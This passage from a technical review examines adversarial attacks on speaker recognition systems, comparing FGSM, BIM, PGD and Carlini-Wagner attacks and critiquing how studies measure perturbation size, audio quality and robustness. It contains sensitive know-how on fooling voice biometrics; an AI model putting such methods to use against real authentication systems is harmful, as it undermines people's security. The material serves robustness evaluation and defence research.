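| 0.01 | 327.7 | −40 dB | 15.6 dB | −4.4 dB |

The last column is for speech at a tenth of the amplitude. The perturbation is the same, so the SNR is 20 dB lower and the speech masks less of the perturbation. The speech level also varies within a single recording. A hiss 30 dB below the average speech level may be louder than the background during a pause, but a single SNR for the whole file doesn't show this.

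Amplitude normalisation complicates comparisons further. Suppose a recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.06 and a peak of 0.5, and software doubles it so that the peak reaches 1. An attack with ε = 0.002 on the louder version has an SNR of at least 35.6 dB instead of 29.5. If the doubling comes after the attack, the SNR stays the same but both norms double. "Scaled to the range -1 to 1" can mean dividing by 32,768 or stretching every recording to fill the range, and a paper should say which. (Some robustness proofs avoid the issue by stating their radius relative to the signal.)

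SNR also depends on how the audio is prepared. Adding four seconds of silence to four seconds of speech halves the speech signal's average power over the file, so the SNR is 3 dB lower for a perturbation that covers the whole file. A percentage can refer to either power or amplitude. *Who is Real Bob?* describes an SNR of 31.5 dB as a perturbation of less than 0.071%, which is a ratio of powers. The corresponding ratio of amplitudes is 2.7%.

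### Why 0.002 became the usual budget

A perturbation budget of 0.002 has been used since at least 2019. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen and colleagues tested the FakeBob attack with seven budgets on two statistical closed-set systems. At 0.002, the attack succeeded in 99% of attempts on both systems, with SNRs of 30.2 and 29.3 dB. At 0.001, its success rate fell to 41% on one system and 87% on the other, and it needed more than twice as many steps. Chen and colleagues chose 0.002 as a compromise between success rate, computing time and distortion.

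Jati and colleagues used the same value in 2020 because it gave FGSM and PGD (projected gradient descent, a generalisation of BIM) an SNR of about 30 dB. When Chen and colleagues released SpeakerGuard, a platform for testing attacks and defences, with their 2022 study, they kept 0.002 to match the two earlier papers. The value was originally the smallest tested budget at which one black-box attack still worked reliably, not a threshold of hearing, and later researchers kept it largely for comparability. White-box attacks can succeed with smaller perturbations, since Jati and colleagues reduced their network to 0% accuracy at an SNR of 40 dB.

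Studies of speech recognition, the task of transcribing words, have allowed larger perturbations. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, cites earlier attacks with maximum changes of 100 and 400 integer steps, or 0.003 and 0.012. It calls a change of 500 steps "fairly perceptible".

An attack may stay well below its budget, ε. Cutting ε from 0.002 to 0.001 in the 2019 experiment raised the SNR by about 6 dB, as expected from the formula. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.01 should have added 14 dB but added only 4.2 on one system and 2.4 on the other, because the attack at ε = 0.05 stopped after 18 steps on average. Each step moved a sample by at most 0.001, so a typical run could not have used much more than a third of its budget. When Chen and colleagues required more confident errors for their transfer attack on Microsoft's Azure service, the attack ran for longer, and the SNR at the same ε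 = 0.05 fell to 6.8 dB. Reports of ε should therefore include the measured SNR.

### Saving the file before scoring it

Attack software computes perturbations as floating-point numbers, but an ordinary audio file stores integers. If the original comes from a 16-bit file, every sample sits exactly on an integer step. Saving the file then rounds away any change smaller than half a step, about 0.000015. If all the changes are that small, the saved file is identical to the original, and an attack that worked on the floating-point samples has no effect once saved.

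Image researchers met this problem earlier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM when it changes pixels by 10% of their range, but does affect the paper's own attack, which makes much smaller changes. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. Many other researchers did not. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested 20 attack tools for images and found that rounding affected most of them and that ten could neither avoid nor reduce the problem.

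Rounding has a small effect at ε = 0.002. A change of 65.5 steps rounds to 66, which slightly exceeds the budget, so the software should enforce the limit again after rounding. The risk is much greater for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its distortion is not set in advance. Jati and colleagues report an SNR of about 75 dB for the L2 version. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.06, that is a perturbation of about a third of one integer step. Rounding would remove most of it unless it is concentrated in a few larger samples, so an accuracy reported at that level is convincing only if it was measured on saved files. SpeakerGuard scores recordings after saving them as 16-bit audio. Its gentlest Carlini-Wagner setting averaged an SNR of 53 dB, which is a perturbation of around four steps.

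Coarser rounding removes only part of a perturbation's effect. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* rounded the samples of attacked recordings to multiples of 256 steps, several times the typical size of the perturbation. On recordings of men, this reduced the EER of a verification system from 56.7% to 18.5%, still far above the 1.2% for clean recordings. Part of the perturbation survives because speech samples usually fall between multiples of 256, so even a small change can alter which multiple some of them round to.

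### PESQ and its versions

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) was designed to predict how listeners would rate speech after a telephone connection. It first matches the levels of the original and altered recordings, filters both as a telephone handset would, and aligns them in time. It then uses a model of the ear to convert each recording into a pattern of loudness over frequency and time. Finally, it measures the differences that should be audible and combines them into a score. The original version of PESQ gives scores from -0.5 to 4.5, and higher is better.

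*Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) explains that "PESQ" now refers to several different scales. The 2001 version gives little weight to sound below 300 or above 3,100 hertz, so a perturbation at 5,000 hertz could be plainly audible and barely affect the score. A later wideband version covers 50 to 7,000 hertz and converts the result to a scale of listener ratings. On the same recordings, the two versions differed by as much as 1.86 points. According to a 2018 correction, the wideband version had used wrong filter coefficients and scored speech 0.8 points too low on average. No openly available software included the correction until Torcoli and colleagues released their own.

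A difference in PESQ version could explain why two papers report different scores on LibriSpeech at almost the same SNR. SpeakerGuard reports a PESQ of 2.70 for PGD at 31.3 dB, while *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* reports 3.64 for a different gradient attack at 31.2 dB. (The second paper rescales the original recording to fit the altered one before computing SNR, which makes little difference for small perturbations.) The second paper probably used the original version of PESQ, because it gives unmodified speech a score of 4.50, the maximum on that scale, whereas the wideband scale goes up to 4.64. The attacks themselves may account for some of the gap, but PESQ scores from papers that don't name their version are not comparable.

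PESQ is also no longer a standard. The International Telecommunication Union deleted it on 5 January 2024, according to the notice on ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), though Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018. In proposing the deletion, ITU explained that PESQ was made for narrowband telephony and is unreliable on modern internet and mobile connections. Its successor, P.863 or POLQA, was first approved by ITU in 2011 and also has a mode for the full range of audible frequencies. Few researchers have switched, and Torcoli and colleagues found more than 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ for 2024 and just over 100 for POLQA.

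### Equal budgets, unequal distortion

FGSM and PGD perturbations with the same ε can differ in SNR and PESQ. In the SpeakerGuard experiments, Chen and colleagues attacked a statistical system with ten enrolled speakers at ε = 0.002. FGSM distorted the speech more, with an SNR of 28.5 dB and a PESQ of 2.23, compared with 31.3 dB and 2.70 for PGD with 100 steps. FGSM was also the weaker attack, leaving the system with 42.3% accuracy, while PGD left it with 0%.

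FGSM changes every sample by the maximum allowed. In PGD, the sign of the gradient can change from step to step, so some samples move back and forth and end up changed by less than the maximum. The 2.8 dB difference means the RMS amplitude of the PGD perturbation was about 73% of FGSM's. With only ten steps, PGD changed the audio even less, at 32.8 dB and 2.85, and accuracy was already 0%.

Jati and colleagues measured SNR and PESQ at four budgets from 0.0005 to 0.005. Both fell as the budget grew, and at 0.0005 the PESQ was above 4. The L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had an SNR about 30 dB higher than FGSM and PGD, and the L2 version had a PESQ of about 4.4. At one point they describe the Carlini-Wagner recordings as "more perceptible" than the others. This must be a slip, because their measurements show the opposite and they conclude that the attack has the best perceptual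 quality.

Two attacks can also differ greatly in SNR but only slightly in PESQ. SpeakerGuard includes an attack called Kenansville, which alters the speech by signal processing without using gradients. Its SNR was 8.7 dB, so its perturbation had almost 100 times the power of FGSM's relative to the speech. Its PESQ was 1.87, just 0.36 points lower than FGSM's.

### What listeners hear

Limited evidence from listening tests suggests that norms work tolerably for noise but badly for comparing different kinds of change. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, 30 students rated how similar the speaker sounded in original and altered recordings. For added random noise, the rank correlation with the ratings was −0.93 for the L2 norm and −0.92 for the L-infinity norm. When the recordings also included changes of pitch or speed and added environmental sounds, these correlations weakened to −0.37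 and −0.46, and the correlation for SNR was only 0.13. A formula fitted to listeners' ratings reached 0.92, though this figure may be inflated because the researchers trained the formula on their own speech samples. The test does not show when people notice an adversarial perturbation, because the added noise was random and the students judged the voice.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues asked listeners directly whether they heard noise in recordings. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 108 questionnaires after attention checks. Of these listeners, 10.7% reported noise in unmodified recordings, 20.2% in recordings attacked with ε = 0.002, and 84.8% in those attacked with ε = 0.1. Most people therefore heard nothing wrong at 0.002, but the rate was nearly double that for clean speech, and the listeners did not have the original for comparison.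 In a separate task, 54.6% thought that an attacked recording and a normal one came from the same speaker, compared with 53.7% for two normal recordings. These similar rates are weak evidence that the attack leaves the voice sounding the same, because barely half of listeners recognised the same voice even in two clean recordings.

Another weakness of online tests is that researchers cannot control the listeners' hearing or equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) points this out and argues that a claim of inaudibility must be tested in a soundproof room with controlled headphones. The 20.2% is therefore probably a low estimate of what attentive people with good headphones would notice.

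Some attacks try to hide the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested this on adversarial recordings designed to keep working despite acoustic distortion. In direct comparisons, listeners judged the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one 91% of the time. However, they still heard noise in 83% of the masked examples, compared with 100% of the unmasked ones and 6% of clean recordings.

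PESQ models hearing, and Torcoli and colleagues found that its scores correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.73 to 0.85 in two tests of processed speech. In another test, which included a system optimised for PESQ, the correlation was only 0.28. An attacker who optimises the perturbation for PESQ could likewise get a good score without making the audio sound better. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected ratings for 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips and concluded that existing measures did not match listeners' judgements closely enough.

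### A recent case where quality is the result

When several attacks do about equally well, quality is what separates them. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, want to protect people's voices from automatic recognition, so the altered speech has to remain pleasant to hear. Their method divides the recording into small regions of time and frequency and finds those with an energy no more than 20 dB below a near-peak level. It perturbs only these loud regions, where the speech should help to mask the change. They tested one-step and iterative versions against other attacks on three verification networks. These are the results for a network with a clean EER of 0.25%:

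| Attack | SNR (dB) | PESQ | EER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.6 | 2.61 | 41.7% |
| PGD | 29.9 | 2.84 | 43.5% |
| BIM | 33.5 | 3.24 | 42.1% |
| BIM with momentum | 34.9 | 3.69 | 42.8% |
| Energy mask, one step | 34.0 | 3.68 | 42.6% |
| Energy mask, iterative | 38.1 | 3.77 | 44.0% |

The attacks' EERs are too similar to help choose between them, but their PESQ scores range from 2.61 to 3.77. One-step masking and BIM have nearly the same SNR, yet masking's PESQ is 0.44 points higher, which suggests that the placement of the perturbation matters as well as its power. BIM with momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, also achieves a high PESQ (3.69) without masking.

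Park and Kim's budget of 0.0002 limits changes to spectral energy, so it is not comparable to the usual budget of 0.002. They call the perturbations imperceptible based on PESQ and SNR, without a listening test.

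## FGSM, BIM and PGD: accuracy at a fixed budget

FGSM, BIM and PGD all search for the perturbation within a fixed budget that raises the network's loss the most. FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step, while BIM and PGD repeat this many times. The same system's accuracy can differ greatly depending on the attack. Joshi and colleagues tested a network that identified the speaker correctly in 91.1% of recordings under FGSM and 2.2% under BIM with the same budget.

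### One step

Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss for a recording $x$ with true speaker $y$, and let $G_i$ be the gradient's value for sample $i$. If the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change almost linearly, then

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i G_i\,\delta_i.$$

Each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every sample moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient value. This is FGSM:

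$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a sample with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The following table uses invented values for four samples, with a budget of 0.002 and BIM steps of 0.0004.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1200 | −0.0310 | 0.0045 | −0.2000 |
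| Gradient at the original | 3.1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −7.5 |
| After FGSM | 0.1220 | −0.0330 | 0.0065 | −0.2020 |
| After one BIM step | 0.1204 | −0.0314 | 0.0049 | −0.2004 |
| Gradient at that point | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −6.0 |
| After two BIM steps | 0.1208 | −0.0310 | 0.0053 | −0.2008 |

Both attacks begin by lowering sample 2, because its gradient is negative. Once the other samples have moved a little, the gradient becomes positive and lowering sample 2 no longer helps, so BIM raises it again in the second step. FGSM takes only one step, so sample 2 stays lowered by the full 0.002.

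### Many steps

BIM starts from the original recording, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = x + \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y)) - x\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps the total change within ε. If sample 1 in the table keeps a positive gradient, it will reach 0.1220 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.1224, but clipping returns it to 0.1220.

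The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $T$ have to be chosen together, because a sample can move by at most $T\alpha$. If $T\alpha < \varepsilon$, the attack can't use its whole budget. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/5$, a common choice, a sample needs five steps to reach the limit and another ten to cross to the opposite limit if its gradient changes sign. Smaller steps follow the changing gradient more closely but take longer to cover the same distance.

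PGD generalises BIM to other norms by replacing the clip function with a projection, which moves a perturbation that is too large to the nearest one allowed. For the L2 norm, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection is

$$P(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

With a limit of 0.5, a perturbation of norm 0.6 thus shrinks by a sixth at every sample.

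PGD often starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original recording. This helps because gradient steps lead only to a nearby peak of the loss, and a different starting point may lead to a higher one. The attacker can run PGD from several starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide written mainly for image classifiers, reports that at least ten random starting points have worked well. Ten runs of 100 steps need 1,000 gradients per recording, compared with one for FGSM.

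The names BIM and PGD overlap in the literature. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines iterative FGSM, another name for BIM, as PGD with the L-infinity norm and a perturbation that starts at zero. Jati and colleagues call their iterative attack PGD but don't mention a random start. If they didn't use one, their attack is BIM. The two attacks are nearly identical, so testing a system with both adds little.

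Their printed formula also mistakenly takes the gradient at the original recording in every step. An attack programmed that way would use the same gradient signs each time and produce the FGSM recording after five steps. Since their PGD results differ greatly from their FGSM results, the software must have recomputed the gradient.

### Why one step can overshoot

The linear approximation holds only near the original recording. Suppose that the loss along the FGSM direction is

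$$L(t) = 0.1 + 2t - t^2,$$

where $t$ is the size of the change in thousandths. The loss starts at 0.1. For cross-entropy, the usual loss, this means that the network gives the right speaker a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%. At $t = 1$ the loss peaks at 1.1 and the probability is down to 33%, but at $t = 2$ both are back where they started. FGSM would therefore do real damage with a budget of 0.001 and none with a budget of 0.002, because it always uses the whole budget.

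BIM with steps of 0.0004 would move to $t$ = 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2. The gradient at 1.2 points backwards, so the next step returns to 0.8, where the probability is about 35%. BIM then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, close to the peak. In a real recording it can do better, since it can reverse direction on some samples and not others, and so leave the original line.

### Two early studies

Jati and colleagues (2020) and Joshi and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known comparisons of one-step and iterative attacks on closed-set identification. The networks they tested are several generations old, so their numbers are historical, but *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) still calls what appears to be the Jati study "a critical baseline".

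Jati and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by 251 people. They made untargeted white-box attacks on the waveforms of the held-out utterances with ε = 0.002, running PGD for 100 steps of ε/5. Mean accuracy over ten training runs fell from 94% to 25% under FGSM and to 0% under PGD. FGSM was much more effective against a larger network of 4.4 million parameters, which they built for their transfer experiments, and reduced its accuracy from 87% to 3%.

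Joshi and colleagues used 40 LibriSpeech speakers, half of them women, with about four minutes of enrolment speech and two minutes of test speech each, or 1,283 test recordings in total. They trained five network designs on more than 6,000 VoxCeleb2 speakers with added noise and reverberation, then retrained the last two layers of each on the 40 speakers. The attacks were again untargeted and white-box, with budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2 and BIM steps of ε/5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last row is for a combination of EfficientNet-b0, the Transformer and ThinResNet34.

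| Network | Clean | FGSM 0.001 | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.1 | BIM 0.0001 | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 96.9 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-b4 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 99.5 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 49.5 | 81.9 | 20.3 | 0.2 |
| ThinResNet34 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
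| Combination of three | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 88.4 | 98.9 | 66.4 | 16.1 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the undefended systems were "inherently robust to FGSM". This is accurate, but it is easy to misread as saying that they were robust to any perturbation of the same size. BIM made ResNet34 misidentify every recording with perturbations no larger than 0.01. Those perturbations are also allowed at a budget of 0.1, so the robust accuracy there is 0%, and the 93.3% measured with FGSM is an overestimate.

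The BIM figures are themselves only upper bounds, and some may be loose. Joshi and colleagues tried 7, 50 and 100 steps but don't say which number produced their main results. They present the 50- and 100-step attacks separately as "strong" ones, which suggests that the main results used seven. With steps of ε/5, a sample needs five steps to reach the limit, which leaves only two more. Seven steps may have been enough for ThinResNet34, but a longer attack might well lower the 30.5% for EfficientNet-b4 and the 66.4% for the combination.

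FGSM worked much better for Jati and colleagues than in the later study. Their small network kept 25% accuracy at a budget of 0.002, while every design in the later study kept at least 76% at 0.01. The reason isn't clear, but their network had six times as many speakers to tell apart and was trained on far less data, without noise, and any of these differences could matter. The two studies agree much more closely on the iterative attacks, which cut the accuracy of single networks to 0% or very nearly 0% in both, with a budget of 0.01 or less.

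### Current embedding networks

Tests from 2026 on newer networks show the same gap between one-step and multi-step attacks, though mostly for verification. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked ECAPA-TDNN on verification trials from 251 LibriSpeech speakers with ε = 0.01. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 99.66% on clean audio to 90.68%, and ten steps of PGD reduced it to 0.38%. They set the PGD step size to the full 0.01, so if PGD started from the original recording, its first step was the same as FGSM and the other nine steps account for the whole difference.

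Such a coarse step may have been a poor choice for their targeted attacks, in which the altered recording has to match a chosen speaker. PGD succeeded in only 12.43% of those, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 82.64%. PGD's low success rate is probably due more to its settings than to the robustness of ECAPA-TDNN.

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of PGD steps in targeted attacks on four embedding networks, using 4,000 VoxCeleb1 trials. The perturbation limit was 30, presumably in 16-bit integer units, which would be a budget of about 0.0009. Each step moved a sample by 1. For ECAPA-TDNN, the EER was 1.25% on clean trials, 27.9% after 10 steps, 70.6% after 50 and 80.6% after 200. An EER above 50% means that impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers. Ten steps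 can use only a third of the budget, so the 27.9% is the EER at an effective limit of 10. The other three networks had lower clean EERs, and 200 steps raised most of the EERs to around 80%.

Park and Kim, by contrast, found EERs between 40% and 44% for both one-step and iterative attacks on three networks. On two of the three, PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM. For example, it raised the EER of ECAPA-TDNN to 41.7%, compared with 43.2% for FGSM. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a faulty iterative attack, because more steps should only help. A likely cause is the step size. Park and Kim took 20 steps of ε/20, so a value that reverses direction even once can no longer reach the limit of ε. Their attack also alters spectral energy instead of waveform samples, which makes their EERs hard to compare with those from the other studies.

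For closed-set identification, the near-zero accuracies that Mousavi and colleagues found in 2026 match the result of 2020.

### When accuracy rises with the budget

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If adversarial accuracy rises, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

Jati and colleagues saw this in their undefended network. As they raised ε from 0.0005 to 0.005, accuracy under FGSM rose and then levelled off, which they call surprising, while accuracy under PGD did not rise. Overshooting would explain both observations.

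Joshi and colleagues' tables contain a clearer case. They also retrained the last layers of ThinResNet34 with random noise added to the speech. Under FGSM, this version's accuracy was 90.0% at ε = 0.001, 92.3% at 0.01 and 93.4% at 0.1. Accuracy was therefore higher at 0.1 than at 0.001, although the perturbation at 0.1 is a hundred times larger and louder than typical speech. BIM reduced the accuracy to 2.3% at 0.001.

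A researcher who has kept the results for each recording can partly repair the accuracy curve without running more attacks. When computing accuracy at a budget of 0.1, they can count a recording as misidentified if any attack with a budget of 0.1 or less succeeded on it. The resulting curve can't rise as the budget grows. This hides any rise in the raw figures, which is a warning sign, so the researcher should report those figures too.

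### When the perturbation gives away the speaker

Joshi and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1, and it was far more accurate under that attack than on clean recordings. Its results at other budgets help explain how this can happen.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 0.0001 | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.001 | 49.4% | 36.1% |
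| 0.01 | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 94.1% | 42.2% |

FGSM uses the true name to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that name. The effect is easiest to see with two speakers, A and B, to whom the network gives scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ and probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \begin{cases} p_B\,\nabla_x(z_B - z_A) & \text{if the speaker is A,}\\ -\,p_A\,\nabla_x(z_B - z_A) & \text{if the speaker is B.}\end{cases}$$

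The probabilities are positive, so the two cases have opposite signs. If $s$ is the sign pattern of $\nabla_x(z_B - z_A)$, FGSM adds $+\varepsilon s$ to a recording if its label is A and $-\varepsilon s$ if its label is B. When $s$ is similar for most recordings, a network in training can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the voice, which researchers call *label leaking*.

It may seem odd that a perturbation designed to raise the loss could point to the right answer. It can because FGSM looks only at the slope at the starting point. Let $u$ be the amount of the pattern $s$ in a recording, with $u = 1$ for the perturbation used in training, and suppose that the network has learned

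$$z_A - z_B = 4u^3 - u.$$

On clean recordings, where $u = 0$, A's lead is zero and the network can only guess. The slope there is negative, so FGSM adds the pattern to a recording of A to lower A's lead. This moves the recording to $u = 1$, where the lead is +3 and the network correctly answers A. FGSM moves a recording of B to $u = -1$, where the lead is −3 and the answer is again correct. A smaller perturbation still causes errors, since at $u = 0.3$ A's lead is about −0.2. BIM with steps of 0.2 would move a recording of A to 0.2 and 0.4, then keep alternating between them, and the network would answer wrongly at both.

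This imaginary network identifies the speaker correctly in every FGSM recording, half of the clean ones and none of the BIM ones. The real network shows a milder form of the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues don't test for label leaking, but one could do so by running FGSM with the network's prediction for the clean recording instead of the true name. If the network only reads the name from the perturbation, its accuracy should fall from 96.1% to around 46%, because its predictions for clean recordings are right only that often.

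Accuracy under BIM rises from 22.2% at ε = 0.01 to 42.2% at ε = 0.2, which is also a warning sign. At the larger budget, each BIM step is 0.04, twenty times the whole budget in the study by Jati and colleagues, so BIM can overshoot too. The 22.2% is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget of 0.01 or more.

Training on FGSM examples can make a network look more robust than it is, even where nothing suggests a leak. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) reports that a network trained this way with ε = 0.002 was 97.6% accurate on clean recordings, 57.0% under FGSM and 9.6% under 40 steps of PGD with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, because the training may simply have made the gradient useless to that attack.

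### Has the attack converged?

An iterative attack can also be too weak, usually because it stops too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. They found that attacks on image classifiers generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million.

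Jati and colleagues ran this kind of check on their most robust network, which they had trained on a mixture of clean recordings and recordings altered by ten steps of PGD. With ε = 0.002, its accuracy was about 48% under 10 steps of PGD, 45% under 20 and 43% under 100. Ten steps were therefore not enough, but going from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy by only two points. The right figure to report is 43%, along with the number of steps, and a longer attack would probably lower it only slightly. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps are enough to bring the perturbation to the edge of the budget.

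*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* reports a similar flattening for the FGSM-trained network, with results of 14.9%, 11.1% and 9.6% under 10, 20 and 40 steps. In Bai and colleagues' test of ECAPA-TDNN, by contrast, the EER was still ten percentage points higher after 200 steps than after 50. Stopping at 50 steps would have underestimated the damage, although the EER of 70.6% at that point already left little doubt that the attack had defeated the system.

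A flat curve shows that more of the same steps won't help, but every run may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss and missed the worst perturbation. Evaluators can test for this with random restarts, a smaller step size, or a different kind of attack, as in the four-attack test by Mousavi and colleagues.

### What an FGSM result can support

Low accuracy under FGSM is good evidence of vulnerability. The larger network of Jati and colleagues was 3% accurate under FGSM, and a stronger attack could not raise that figure. FGSM is also useful for checking an iterative attack, which should lower accuracy at least as much.

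High accuracy under FGSM is very weak evidence of accuracy under other perturbations of the same size. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was intended to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not as a strong test of robustness. A defence may raise accuracy under FGSM only by curving the loss surface so that a single step overshoots.

FGSM also does not reliably rank systems. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with ε = 0.001, ThinResNet34 was more accurate than the Transformer under FGSM (91.1% vs. 80.6%) but less accurate under BIM (2.2% vs. 20.3%).

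Computing time is a weak reason to test only FGSM. Bhattacharya and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds per recording for FGSM and 1.98 seconds for ten steps of PGD. At that speed, running ten-step PGD on Joshi and colleagues' 1,283 recordings would take about 42 minutes, and a 100-step attack would take about seven hours.

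## The Carlini-Wagner attack: the smallest perturbation that works

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the system misidentify the speaker, whereas FGSM, BIM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test defensive distillation, a way of training image classifiers that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image, whether or not the classifier had been trained with distillation.

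### The objective

Ideally, the attacker would minimise the size of the perturbation on the condition that the name is wrong. But that condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. The attack replaces it with a number and minimises a sum, which Joshi and colleagues write in this form:

$$D(x, x+\delta) + c\, m(x+\delta).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two recordings, usually the L2 norm of the perturbation or its square, and the constant $c$ sets how much an error is worth relative to distance. The *margin loss* $m$ is

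$$m(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big),$$

where $y$ is the true speaker and $z_j$ is the network's score for speaker $j$ before it converts scores to probabilities. The *confidence parameter* κ is the lead that a wrong speaker must have before the loss reaches zero.

In the following invented example with three speakers, the true speaker is A.

| Recording | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Lead of A | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 2 |
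|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Small perturbation | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Larger | 4.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Larger still | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.2 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |

With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero as soon as B's score passes A's. After that, only the distance term matters, so the attack starts to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 2, the loss stays above zero until B's score leads by two, which makes B at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as A. An older attack minimised a similar sum but used cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the system becomes more confident in the wrong speaker, so that attack could keep adding distortion after the system had already misidentified the speaker.

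Speaker C doesn't affect the example because B always scores higher. The attack can therefore miss the smallest perturbation, since C might be reachable with a smaller one even though B starts closer in score. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner preferred to run a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keep the result with the smallest perturbation. With 251 speakers, that means 250 attacks per recording, so speaker researchers usually use the faster untargeted attack instead.

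### The search for c

If $c$ is too small, leaving the recording almost unchanged costs less than causing an error. Suppose that A's lead falls steadily with the size $d$ of the perturbation, as $1.5 - 0.3d$, and that $D = d^2$. Until the lead reaches zero at $d = 5$, the attack minimises

$$d^2 + c\,(1.5 - 0.3d),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0.15c$. With $c = 10$ the attack therefore stops at $d = 1.5$ and with $c = 20$ at $d = 3$, and the system still answers A both times. With $c = 40$ it reaches 5. The attack then tries $c = 30$, which fails at 4.5, and $c = 35$, which works.

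In this simple case, every $c$ above 33.3 gives the same answer. On a real network, a large $c$ makes the attack ignore distance until it has caused an error, so it may cross into another speaker's region at a point farther away than necessary. The attack therefore uses two nested loops. The inner loop runs gradient descent for one value of $c$, and the outer loop raises $c$ after a failure and lowers it after a success. The attack keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

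This takes time. In their tests with the SpeakerGuard platform, Chen and colleagues tried nine values of $c$ per recording and ran 900 to 9,000 iterations, compared with at most 200 for PGD.

### Without a budget, the distance is the result

An attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can always succeed, if only by replacing the whole recording with somebody else's. The CW attack has no such limit, so it should bring any system close to 0% accuracy, and a figure well above that means the search failed. This is why Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report distortion instead of success rate for unbounded attacks.

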